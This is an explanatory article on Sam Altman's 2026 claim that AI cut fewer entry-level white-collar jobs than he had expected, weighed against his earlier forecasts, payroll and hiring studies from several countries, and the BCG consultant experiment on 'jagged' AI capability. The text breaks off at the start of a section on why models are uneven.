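# Altman's explanation for slower job losses: jagged AI capability and the human part of work

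## What did Altman say in May and June 2026, and what had he expected before?

Sam Altman has been chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, since 2019. He founded the company in 2015 with Elon Musk and several AI researchers, at first as a nonprofit. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within nine weeks, according to The Atlantic's 2023 profile of Altman, *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?* Interviewers have often asked him since then how the technology will affect people's jobs, and his answers have not always been the same.

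In late spring 2026, Altman became more optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. On 26 May, he told Matt Comyn, the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he had expected by then. He was speaking by video link to a conference in Sydney. On 1 June, he said much the same to David Faber of the American business channel CNBC and explained his reasons more fully. He gave one of his two main reasons, that AI models are "jagged", only in the CNBC interview.

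Both interviews rely on a distinction between tasks and jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as drafting a memo, and a job is all the tasks, responsibilities and relationships that an employer pays one person for. A first-year analyst at a bank may draft six memos a week, but she also has to work out which memo her boss wants, chase the colleague who has the figures, notice when a figure can't be right, and take the blame if a wrong one goes out. Software that drafts good memos takes over one of her tasks. Whether she loses her job depends on how much she is still needed for the rest, and on whether the bank responds by hiring fewer analysts or asking for more memos.

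Turning a forecast about tasks into a forecast about jobs requires added assumptions. People often do this, and OpenAI has too. Altman conceded to Faber that the company should have described a recent model as beating professionals "at small tasks in 44 occupations". Its announcement had left out the qualification about small tasks.

### Sydney, 26 May

Commonwealth Bank's write-up, *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), is the best record of the first conversation. In it Altman says OpenAI was "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", and gives entry-level office work as an example of what it got wrong. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) quotes him more fully, saying he was "delighted to be wrong" because he had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by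 now".

The reason Altman gave in Sydney was that he had come to see a "human part" of employment that AI could not replace, according to the full Reuters report, carried by the South African site TechCentral. He reached this view partly by letting an AI answer his email and his messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, and then going back to answering some of them himself. The title of Morrissey's conference report for the Australian news agency AAP, *'Surprisingly dehumanising'*, comes from Altman's description of watching the AI reply for him. He said the experience had changed his view of the jobs picture "in both positive and negative ways", though in the published accounts he didn't explain the negative ones.

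Altman also discussed how far firms had adopted AI. He said the models were "incredibly smart", but that anyone looking at the economy would have to say "we're still very early". Comyn's audience of business leaders wanted to know where the productivity and revenue gains were. Altman said these would take a little longer, and that he would be "more concerned" if people were still asking a year later. This seems slightly at odds with his remark, in the same conversation, that companies had adopted AI coding tools about as fast as he had ever seen large firms adopt anything. The two statements may both be true if programming is far ahead of everything else.

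In the bank's account, Altman doesn't offer slow adoption as a reason for the missing job losses, but it could be an alternative to the reason he gave. If most firms have barely started using the models, then nobody has yet tried very hard to replace the human part of work, and the survival of junior jobs is weak evidence that AI can't replace it.

The headlines made Altman sound more certain than he was. Reuters opened with him saying that AI would not lead to a global "jobs apocalypse". In the quotation further down, he said he didn't expect "the kind of jobs apocalypse" that some companies "in our space" talk about, which does not rule out less severe job losses. He said of his earlier warnings that he had seen a real risk and thought people should discuss it, and added "it still may". He cited no job figures.

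He didn't name the companies in his industry either, but the most likely candidate is Anthropic, the rival lab that makes the Claude models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported his remarks alongside those of Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, who told a Vatican conference that same week that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale".

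### CNBC, 1 June

The second interview took place on a building site in Saline, Michigan, where OpenAI and its partners were building a data centre for perhaps $45 billion to $50 billion. Most of the conversation was about money and computing power. When Faber got to jobs, he said Altman had been "fairly sobering" on the subject in the past and now seemed to be saying he had been wrong, and asked what had changed his mind.

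In the transcript CNBC (2026) released, Altman began his reply by saying he should answer "I'm not sure". He then described a "positive update" from watching companies adopt coding tools. He said the companies he knew that used AI most were also hiring most, while those that talked about AI layoffs tended to use it least. He gave no names or numbers.

Altman then said, in the sentence that people have quoted most, "I think I underestimated how jagged these models are going to be." Jagged here means that a model is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder to a person. He said the models do some things "incredibly well" but don't do "long-term, complex task supervision well at all". He concluded that people who are good at using the models create far more value than either people without them or the models alone, and he expected that to "go on for much longer".

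He then returned to the theme from Sydney and broadened it beyond his earlier example, his own inbox. He talked about colleagues who want to collaborate with each other, customers who want to speak to somebody at the company before they buy, and audiences who care about the person behind a piece of creative work. He thought the AI industry had "underestimated how much we're going to be able to keep people at the center" of the economy.

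Altman gave these two reasons together in one long answer, but different changes could make each one stop applying. Better models could in principle remove the jaggedness, perhaps quickly. Customers' wish to deal with a person might survive any amount of technical progress, or it might fade as people get used to the alternative, and the next model release won't settle which. If jaggedness is the main reason job losses have been slower, junior employees are protected only temporarily, for an unknown length of time. If the main reason is the preference for a person, some of them have something closer to a permanent position, provided they work in jobs where customers care about that. Altman didn't say how much weight he put on each reason.

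### The forecasts from 2023 to March 2026

Working out what Altman had expected takes some care, because he tends to give a warning and a reassurance together, and reporters tend to report only one.

News reports of Altman's appearance before a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023, for example, emphasized different parts of what he said about jobs. Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI CEO says AI chatbots will ‘entirely automate away some jobs’*, led with the warning in that title, which referred to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* reported that he was "very optimistic" about future jobs and described ChatGPT as "good at doing tasks, not jobs". Both reports are accurate. The longer quotation in Rappler shows that he expected a "significant impact on jobs" and called the form of that impact "very difficult to predict".

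Three weeks later, at an Economic Times event in India, Altman said the AI systems of the day were "actually not very good at all at doing whole jobs", as Mollman (2023) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are ‘very good at doing tasks’*. A programmer using them was in effect managing a team of "extremely, extremely junior developers" who could each do only a one-minute task at a time. He added, "Someday they’ll do 10-minute tasks, and then they’ll do an hour task." The human would still have to decide what to build and how the pieces fit together, though "maybe it eventually learns that, too". He expected some jobs to disappear and be replaced by better ones that were hard to imagine. He gave no dates, but he worried about speed. He said society could adapt to almost any change in the labour market over two generations, but this one might come much faster.

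That summer he was blunter with The Atlantic. He complained that people in AI liked to pretend the technology would only ever supplement workers, and said, "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop." Critics quoted this line again in 2026, including in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take Your Job*.

In June 2025, on a panel with the head of the data company Snowflake, Altman said that AI was now "like an intern that can work for a couple of hours" and would at some point resemble an experienced software engineer who could work for a couple of days. Fore (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ready for entry-level jobs*, presented this as a statement about employment, but Altman's quoted words were about how long the system could work and how senior a person it resembled. He did talk about employment on his brother Jack's podcast the same month,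 saying that "A lot of jobs will go away" and that people had always been good at finding new things to do.

At a live taping that month of Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, the hosts asked Altman and his chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, about a recent forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that unemployment might reach 10% to 20%. Asked whether they agreed, the answer was "No". Lightcap said that OpenAI worked with businesses of every kind and had seen no evidence of firms replacing their entry-level staff wholesale. Altman allowed that whole categories of jobs might disappear, that this would be very painful for the people in them, and that it would probably happen faster than in earlier technological shifts. But he said that losing half the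 jobs in a few years was not "how society really works", and that "the inertia of society" would slow things down even if the technology were ready. Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, written by one of the hosts, summarised OpenAI's position as a claim that technology takes longer to spread than Amodei was suggesting.

On the same stage, Altman also said he expected entry-level people to "do the best here", because they were the most fluent with the tools. In Sydney eleven months later, he was delighted to have been wrong in expecting more of their jobs to vanish. His flat "No" to Amodei's prediction that half would go doesn't contradict this, since he could have rejected that figure and still expected, say, a tenth. But it's hard to see why he would expect the same group both to do best and to lose their jobs first. Maybe his private expectations were gloomier than his public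 ones, or maybe he held both views loosely and used whichever suited the question.

Altman came closest to a testable forecast on 22 July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital. He said that some areas of work would be "totally, totally gone" and named customer support as one, but he gave no date. He claimed that an AI system could already do everything a company's human support agents could, and that it answered immediately and made no mistakes. He said he didn't mind at all that there was no human on the line.

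The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) also records Altman telling the bankers that "no one knows what happens next" and that smart-sounding predictions about AI and the economy were worth little. He said that models could not yet handle tasks "as long-horizon as humans can", which he called a big limitation. He also said that he wanted a human doctor, though he maintained that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors. These last two remarks are early versions of his 2026 explanations, jagged AI capability and the human part of work, which he offered ten months later as the things he had got wrong.

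Altman's statements in August 2025 were similarly mixed. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*, reported him saying that "some classes of jobs will totally go away", but also that he would feel like the luckiest kid in history if he were graduating from college that year. In an interview with Cleo Abram, whose transcript The Singju Post (2025) dates to 8 August, he came even closer to what he would say in Sydney. He said, in Versolexis's wording, that the ways in which the models were good did not capture many other things "that we need people to do or care about people doing".

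Altman sounded more pessimistic at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he said that "Current jobs are going to get disrupted" and that it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU" (the type of processor that runs AI models). For once he also gave dates. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports him saying that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years off, and that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than human brains did. At a BlackRock conference in Washington on 11 March, he said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, which would change if people in many current jobs couldn't outwork a GPU. He didn't think anyone knew what to do about it. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports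 that he also predicted "a painful adjustment" over the next few years and said that agents (AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves, using tools such as email or a browser) would very soon handle tasks lasting days or weeks. But in the same speech he complained that almost every company making layoffs blamed AI "whether or not it really is about AI".

### How precise were they?

Altman's statements about job losses were not very specific. None of them gives a number of jobs, a share of employment, or a year by which junior office work would shrink. The only dates he gave, in February, were for what AI would be able to do. The only percentage comes from Gizmodo, which quotes him as saying that AI would handle 40% of work tasks "in the not very distant future", but that figure covers tasks, not jobs, and the deadline is vague. The only occupation he named as doomed was customer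 support.

In Sydney, Altman said he had expected more jobs to be gone "by now", which implies a schedule, but his public statements don't contain one. We therefore can't measure how wrong he was, and have to take his word for the gap between what he expected and what happened. Amodei's forecast includes a share of jobs and an outer limit of five years, so it will be clearly right or wrong by the summer of 2030. Coverage that grouped the two men together as backing away from their predictions made Altman's sound more precise than they were.

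Altman's 2026 claim that he had underestimated how jagged AI would be is mostly consistent with his statement in June 2023 that AI was good at tasks and bad at whole jobs. In India, he described AI as managing one minute of work, then ten, then an hour, which implies that its abilities would extend fairly evenly until they covered whole jobs. He knew there was a gap between tasks and jobs, but he seems to have assumed it would close as AI handled longer tasks. In 2026 he complained that AI could handle longer tasks but the gap remained, because the models still couldn't supervise a complicated piece of work over time.

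In a BlackRock talk in March 2026, according to Lichtenberg's paraphrase, Altman said agents would very soon take on multi-week tasks and behave much like a senior employee. Less than twelve weeks later, he told CNBC that models did long, complex supervision badly and that the advantage of having a person in charge would last much longer. These statements don't strictly conflict, because the March one was a prediction and an agent that can keep running for two weeks may still be a poor supervisor. But no account of either appearance includes an explanation of what he learned between March and June that changed his timeline. The hiring pattern he described to Faber is a reason to be calmer about jobs, but it has no obvious bearing on how soon a model will be able to run a project.

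### Why now?

Critics had a simpler explanation for Altman's change of message. OpenAI was reportedly about to file for a share offering that could value it at $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. Altman had told The Atlantic in 2023 that he would not take OpenAI public, but on CNBC he said he assumed it would happen and called it "a financing event". His host in Sydney, Commonwealth Bank, was also a customer. It had announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI in August 2025 that included ChatGPT for its staff. Public opinion of AI was also worsening. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More* cites a Pew survey from March in which about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Altman told Faber that it was "a terrible message" for an AI company to announce that it might destroy all the jobs and become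 the most valuable company in the world. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, put the planned share offerings in the headline. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* called the timing "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs", and Gizmodo's writer saw crisis management. Altman had already defended himself in Sydney: "We try to think out loud". With so much of society affected, he said, he preferred "too much transparency and occasionally being wrong".

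None of this settles whether his reasons are true. Gizmodo's writer suggested that the old warnings also served Altman's interests, by attracting investors who wanted a machine that cuts labour costs. If so, self-interest explains the gloomy and cheerful messages equally well and can't help us choose between them. It is still a good reason to discount claims that rest on his word alone, such as the hiring record of companies he knows. Others can independently measure how uneven the models are and how much people care about dealing with a person.

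## Were office job losses really small by late 2026?

Altman's two reasons need testing only if job losses really were small, and he gave no figures to show this. Economists in several countries have tracked employment since ChatGPT came out, and their findings for the workforce as a whole mostly support him. People in their early twenties, the usual candidates for entry-level office jobs, have done much worse, though economists disagree about how much of the difference is due to AI.

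### Total employment

The most detailed American figures come from ADP, a company that processes payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied a sample of its records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. So a bookkeeper's exposure is high even if her employer has never bought any AI.

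Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread displacement across the economy. They cite researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, among others, who found no broad decline in exposed jobs in 2025. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 Danish working paper by Humlum and Vestergaard, also concludes that the effects on the labor market were small.

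A gloomier count came out in November 2026 in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the report's figures in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have had if growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 path. Most of that shortfall is jobs that were never added, but white-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

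Exposed occupations grew in ADP's records while white-collar employment shrank nationally, but the two results cover different groups of jobs. The ADP sample also includes only firms with unbroken records since January 2021. Firms that survive tend to grow, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues confirm that employment in their sample grew faster than in national statistics. The 4% figure therefore probably overstates national growth. Comparisons between groups within the sample should be less affected.

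The Burning Glass figure has a different weakness. It measures office jobs against a trend line, so anything that has slowed office hiring since 2019 adds to the missing 1.5 million. Burning Glass accepts that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, and the timing supports this. The decline dates from April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release. Two months later, by Altman's account, AI coding tools could still manage only one-minute tasks. It's hard to believe that AI this limited had already removed many office jobs, so something else probably started the decline, even if AI has since prolonged it.

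### Employees aged 22 to 25

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a different pattern among the youngest employees. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the three less exposed groups, the number in that age group rose by about 10%. If the number in the most exposed occupations had grown at the same rate, there would have been 110 young employees in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. There were 89, or 19% fewer, which is the study's headline result.

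By contrast, employment grew by about 10% among older employees, aged 35 to 49, in the two most exposed groups of occupations.

Junior employment in the more exposed jobs fell by 11%, and growth in the comparison group accounts for the rest of the 19% gap, so the headline figure is not the share of junior jobs that AI has destroyed. The gap may also count some people twice. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst and takes a hotel job instead lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second. Growth in less exposed work offset most of the losses, and total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. That is still a poor result, because employment grew in every older age group in the sample.

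The study's headline figure is also now calculated differently. Earlier versions led with declines of 13% and then 16%, which came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms. The new figure, 19%, is a plain comparison of totals. Calculated this way, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, so the gap is widening, but more slowly than the sequence of headline figures suggests.

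Job advertisements show a similar pattern. Irwin and Brown, citing the Burning Glass study, report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the broader economy, that share hardly changed. Advertisements are weaker evidence than payrolls because employers sometimes advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

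### Why layoff counts miss unfilled jobs

The number of people in an occupation can fall without layoffs if employers hire fewer people than leave. Suppose a bank has 100 junior analysts. In a normal year, 30 of them resign, move elsewhere or are promoted, and the bank hires 30 replacements. If it hires only 20 one year, it ends the year with 90 analysts, a 10% fall, without dismissing anyone. It has no redundancies to announce, and no former employee claims unemployment benefit. Ten more people would have been hired in a normal year, but neither they nor the bank can tell who they are.

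The unemployment rate counts these people only if they have no work and are looking for it. A graduate who waits tables counts as employed, and one who stays at university for another degree and isn't looking for a job counts as outside the labour force.

The ADP records fit this account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that since 2022 employees of every age have become less likely to leave their jobs, whether or not their occupations are highly exposed to AI. Among young people, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If firms were dismissing juniors to replace them with AI, departures from exposed jobs should have risen. Instead, hiring fell, and it fell further for young people in exposed work. The Burning Glass researchers likewise say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". California may be a partial exception.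 Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims there, by Hyman and colleagues, that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

This limits how much weight to put on what AI executives say they see at their customers. OpenAI's chief operating officer had seen no firms replacing their entry-level staff wholesale, but he would not have noticed a firm that simply hired fewer graduates each year. Counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI also miss this drop in hiring.

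### How researchers try to isolate AI's effect

When ChatGPT was released, US interest rates had been rising since March 2022 and technology firms were slowing their hiring after the pandemic. Either could reduce junior hiring without AI. Fortune (2026) recalled that critics objected as soon as the first version of the ADP study appeared in August 2025, and rising interest rates became one of the main alternative explanations. Researchers can't observe those years without AI, so they look for comparisons in which each possible cause would have a different effect.

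One such comparison is by age. If demand for accounting falls, accountants of all ages should suffer, but only the young ones fell behind. But firms in a slump usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which mostly hurts people who don't have a job yet. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, argue that the business cycle is still to blame. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree. In those groups, exposed and less exposed jobs are closer in how much they depend on new entrants, so a general freeze should have hit both about equally.

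They also use regression, a method for estimating the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. For each of 608 occupations they take y, the percentage change in the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed since November 2022, and fit an equation of this form:

y = a + b₂Q₂ + b₃Q₃ + b₄Q₄ + b₅Q₅ + cX + error

Q₅ equals 1 if the occupation is in the most exposed fifth and 0 otherwise, and Q₂ to Q₄ do the same for the groups in between. X measures a rival explanation, such as the occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The coefficient b₅ is the gap between the most and least exposed occupations after allowing for X. If interest rates were the real cause of the gap, including this sensitivity in the equation should push b₅ towards zero.

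| What the researchers hold constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction work, tend to have low AI exposure. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. It may miss, for example, a consultancy that cut its graduate intake in 2023 because its clients could no longer borrow cheaply.

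Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, and the 8 points that remain after controlling for all three factors could easily be due to chance. If AI is best at the sort of knowledge that universities teach, then a high share of graduates is part of what makes an occupation vulnerable, and controlling for it removes some of AI's effect. If something else has hurt graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, then leaving education out wrongly attributes that harm to AI. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the data can't easily separate these possibilities or show whether AI's effect is closer to 18 points or to 8.

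In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young people has fallen overall, with little difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI. In occupations with few graduates, the difference is clear for workers up to age 30. This pattern fits AI displacing junior clerks better than AI displacing graduate trainees, although both hold entry-level office jobs.

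Brynjolfsson and colleagues check for overhiring by going back to 2018. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between then and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom, and by November 2022 the exposed occupations were roughly back where they had started. A correction should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years and took another 17 points. Still, exposed occupations had been losing ground for two years before ChatGPT existed, so whatever caused the earlier decline could also have caused some of the later one.

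A slump confined to the technology industry is easier to rule out. The estimate hardly changes when the researchers leave out all computer occupations, and it is only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms. This also counts against blaming a 2022 tax change that stopped American firms from deducting software development costs immediately. The researchers also compare employees within the same firm in the same month, which removes any shock that hits a whole firm equally. The results are in the same direction, but their precision varies and they are sensitive to how the researchers clean the data.

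Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, find that it explains much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that the link remained. They think the results differ because of the different data sources.

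The Census Bureau's American Community Survey provides an independent check on the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the youngest workers in the most and least exposed occupations was about 2 percentage points in the survey, small enough to be noise, against 13 points in the ADP sample. But in professional, information and financial services, the industries that matter most for a claim about office jobs, both sources show a large gap, 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP. The overall difference comes mostly from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than those in less exposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its 2024 responses may account for part of this.

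### France, Canada and Britain

French researchers have found a similar pattern. In the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Fewer contracts are ending too. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

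The French study also compares firms and finds no significant difference in total employment between those that report using AI intensively and the rest. This fits Altman's remark to CNBC that the companies he knew using AI most were also hiring most, though the study doesn't show that heavy users hire more. But firms choose whether to adopt AI. If growing firms are quicker to buy new tools, adopters will look healthy even if the tools reduce their need for juniors. Total employment can also stay the same while firms keep more experienced staff and hire fewer beginners.

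Other French evidence shows why the unemployment rate is a poor guide to job losses. OFCE (2026), an economic research institute in Paris, reports that the unemployment rate among people aged 15 to 24 rose by 2.8 points over a year, to 21.5% at the end of 2025. The share of young people in employment also rose, by 0.4 points. The unemployment rate went up mainly because many more young people were working or looking for work.

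Programming is the clearest French case of fewer workers producing more. Insee (2026), the national statistics office, finds that programming employment has declined over the past two years in both France and the United States while the industry's value added has risen. The decline seems to have mostly affected young people entering the field. In an ordinary slump, output would fall along with jobs. Rising output with fewer workers is consistent with automation, although other productivity improvements could also produce it. The French Treasury considers it too early to calculate AI's total effect on employment because the data cover a short period and firms' use of AI is still modest (DG Trésor, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026).

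The Canadian evidence is weaker. Total employment in Canada grew between November 2022 and December 2025 at every level of potential occupational exposure to AI, though more slowly for younger and less educated employees. The Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* reports little sign of a large effect, but finds hints that some people are having more trouble getting jobs in the most exposed occupations.

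Institut du Québec (2026), a research institute, suggests reasons other than AI why vulnerable occupations in the province have stagnated since late 2022. Many of these jobs require few qualifications, and the workers can't easily move to other work, so they suffer more in any downturn. They were hurt first by interest rates and later by trade tensions. The institute notes that the same occupations also lost far more jobs than others during the pandemic, before ChatGPT. In the American payroll data, however, exposed occupations did relatively well during the pandemic. The jobs classed as "exposed" may therefore be rather different in the two countries, and an explanation that works in Quebec may not apply to the United States.

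SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites research on Britain that found negative effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. The research found that these effects began in 2022 and were similar to those in the United States.

### Altman's claim against the figures

If Altman's claim in Sydney meant only that AI has not caused mass unemployment, the evidence supports it. Total employment grew in the ADP sample, and neither the French nor the Canadian research shows a general fall that could be attributed to AI. Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear also looks far from coming true so far. Junior employment in the exposed American occupations fell by 11% in three and a half years, and AI may have caused only part of that decline.

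The largest payroll study shows young people falling well behind in work exposed to AI. A separate government survey shows nearly the same gap in the main office industries, and French hiring has moved the same way. This evidence doesn't support the impression, encouraged by headlines about a cancelled "jobs apocalypse", that beginners have come through unharmed. The causes are uncertain, but graduates who can't find a first job are harmed even if the reason turns out to be interest rates.

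If Altman had privately expected about a tenth of exposed junior jobs to disappear, the decline in the ADP sample had passed that level within weeks of his Sydney appearance. His June 2025 prediction that entry-level people would "do the best here" has held up poorly, at least for employment. The youngest of the six age groups in the ADP sample was the only one to shrink.

### Age and occupation

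Altman's two reasons lead to different expectations about who should keep their jobs. If jobs survive because AI's abilities are jagged, people who mainly do separate tasks should see their position worsen, while people who supervise long, complicated work should keep or improve theirs, so experience would protect workers. If jobs survive because people want to deal with a person, protection should depend mostly on the occupation, since a younger worker is as much a person as an older one.

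The American data show a strong difference by age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined their payroll records with Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models, which separate tasks handed over to the model from tasks a person does alongside it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for people over 40. Where people mainly worked alongside the model, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew somewhat faster.

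The researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which people gain through years of practice. Young employees have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. The researchers' own test results were mixed. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education, but the link between codified knowledge and weak junior employment lost statistical significance after the same adjustment.

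This pattern fits jaggedness fairly well, but it is a problem for Altman, who offered jaggedness as a reason why entry-level jobs had survived. If the ADP pattern does reflect AI, the models' unevenness has mainly protected experienced staff, who do more of the work that models do badly. It gives much less protection to beginners who mostly draft, summarise and check.

A preference for dealing with a person explains the age pattern less well. SIEPR includes customer service, which consists of dealing with people, among the exposed occupations in which older workers' employment stayed fairly stable or grew while young workers' employment declined. Callers who insist on a human seldom know that person's age, so their preference can't explain why younger workers fared worse. The preference might still protect older workers indirectly if clients want an adviser they have known for years, since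 beginners haven't had time to build such relationships.

Differences between occupations are more favourable to Altman's second reason, but they are hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that therapists, social workers, lawyers and sales managers could all do much of their work remotely, yet have relatively low exposure scores. These jobs all involve a lot of contact with people, but so do the jobs of bank tellers and receptionists, which score high. In France, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations to remote work, on the grounds that the more easily people can do a job from home, the easier it is to automate. Jobs that require someone to be physically present may be safer, but employment totals alone can't show whether that is because customers like having a person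 there or because a language model can't do the physical part of the work.

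## What does it mean that AI models are jagged?

An AI model is jagged if it fails at tasks that look no harder than the ones it does well. For example, it might summarise a forty-page contract well but miscount the bars in a chart on the last page. A chess program that can't write letters isn't jagged in this sense, because nobody expects it to. Tests of the models can show which parts of a job AI does badly, which employment totals can't show.

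Employers have to find out task by task what a jagged model can do, because a model that does something difficult may still fail at something easier. With a new analyst, a manager can usually assume that someone who handles the difficult work can also handle the easier work.

### The consultant experiment

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. A working paper on the experiment came out in September 2023, when there was almost no rigorous evidence on AI in professional work, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The journal version is Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

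The researchers recruited 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. They used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results don't describe current models.

About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders scored the quality of their work about a third higher. The weaker consultants gained the most, but the stronger ones gained too.

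The other half had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the training materials. The gap between the two AI groups is statistically weak, so it doesn't establish that training made people worse. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a partner at the firm who judged a junior's memo by how well it read would have been misled.

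Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the tasks to produce this contrast. They tested drafts on GPT-4 and revised them until one set suited it and the brand problem didn't. The experiment therefore shows that tasks that seem similarly difficult can differ in how well they suit GPT-4, and that skilled people don't always notice. It doesn't show how much of a consultant's week goes to each kind of task, and it included only one problem that didn't suit GPT-4.

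The experiment also measured people using AI, while later writers mostly apply the word "jagged" to the models themselves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence next to "holes" of high error, where a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. On this view, the main problem is that users can't see the holes, so a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies the word more broadly, to the gap between robots, which succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, and software agents, which keep improving on tests. That seems to me a comparison of two technologies rather than unevenness in one.

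Altman uses "jagged" differently again. The weakness he named on CNBC was supervising long and complex work, which most people would expect to be harder than drafting a memo. That limit is unsurprising, whereas the consultants couldn't tell where the model's limit was.

### Why models are uneven

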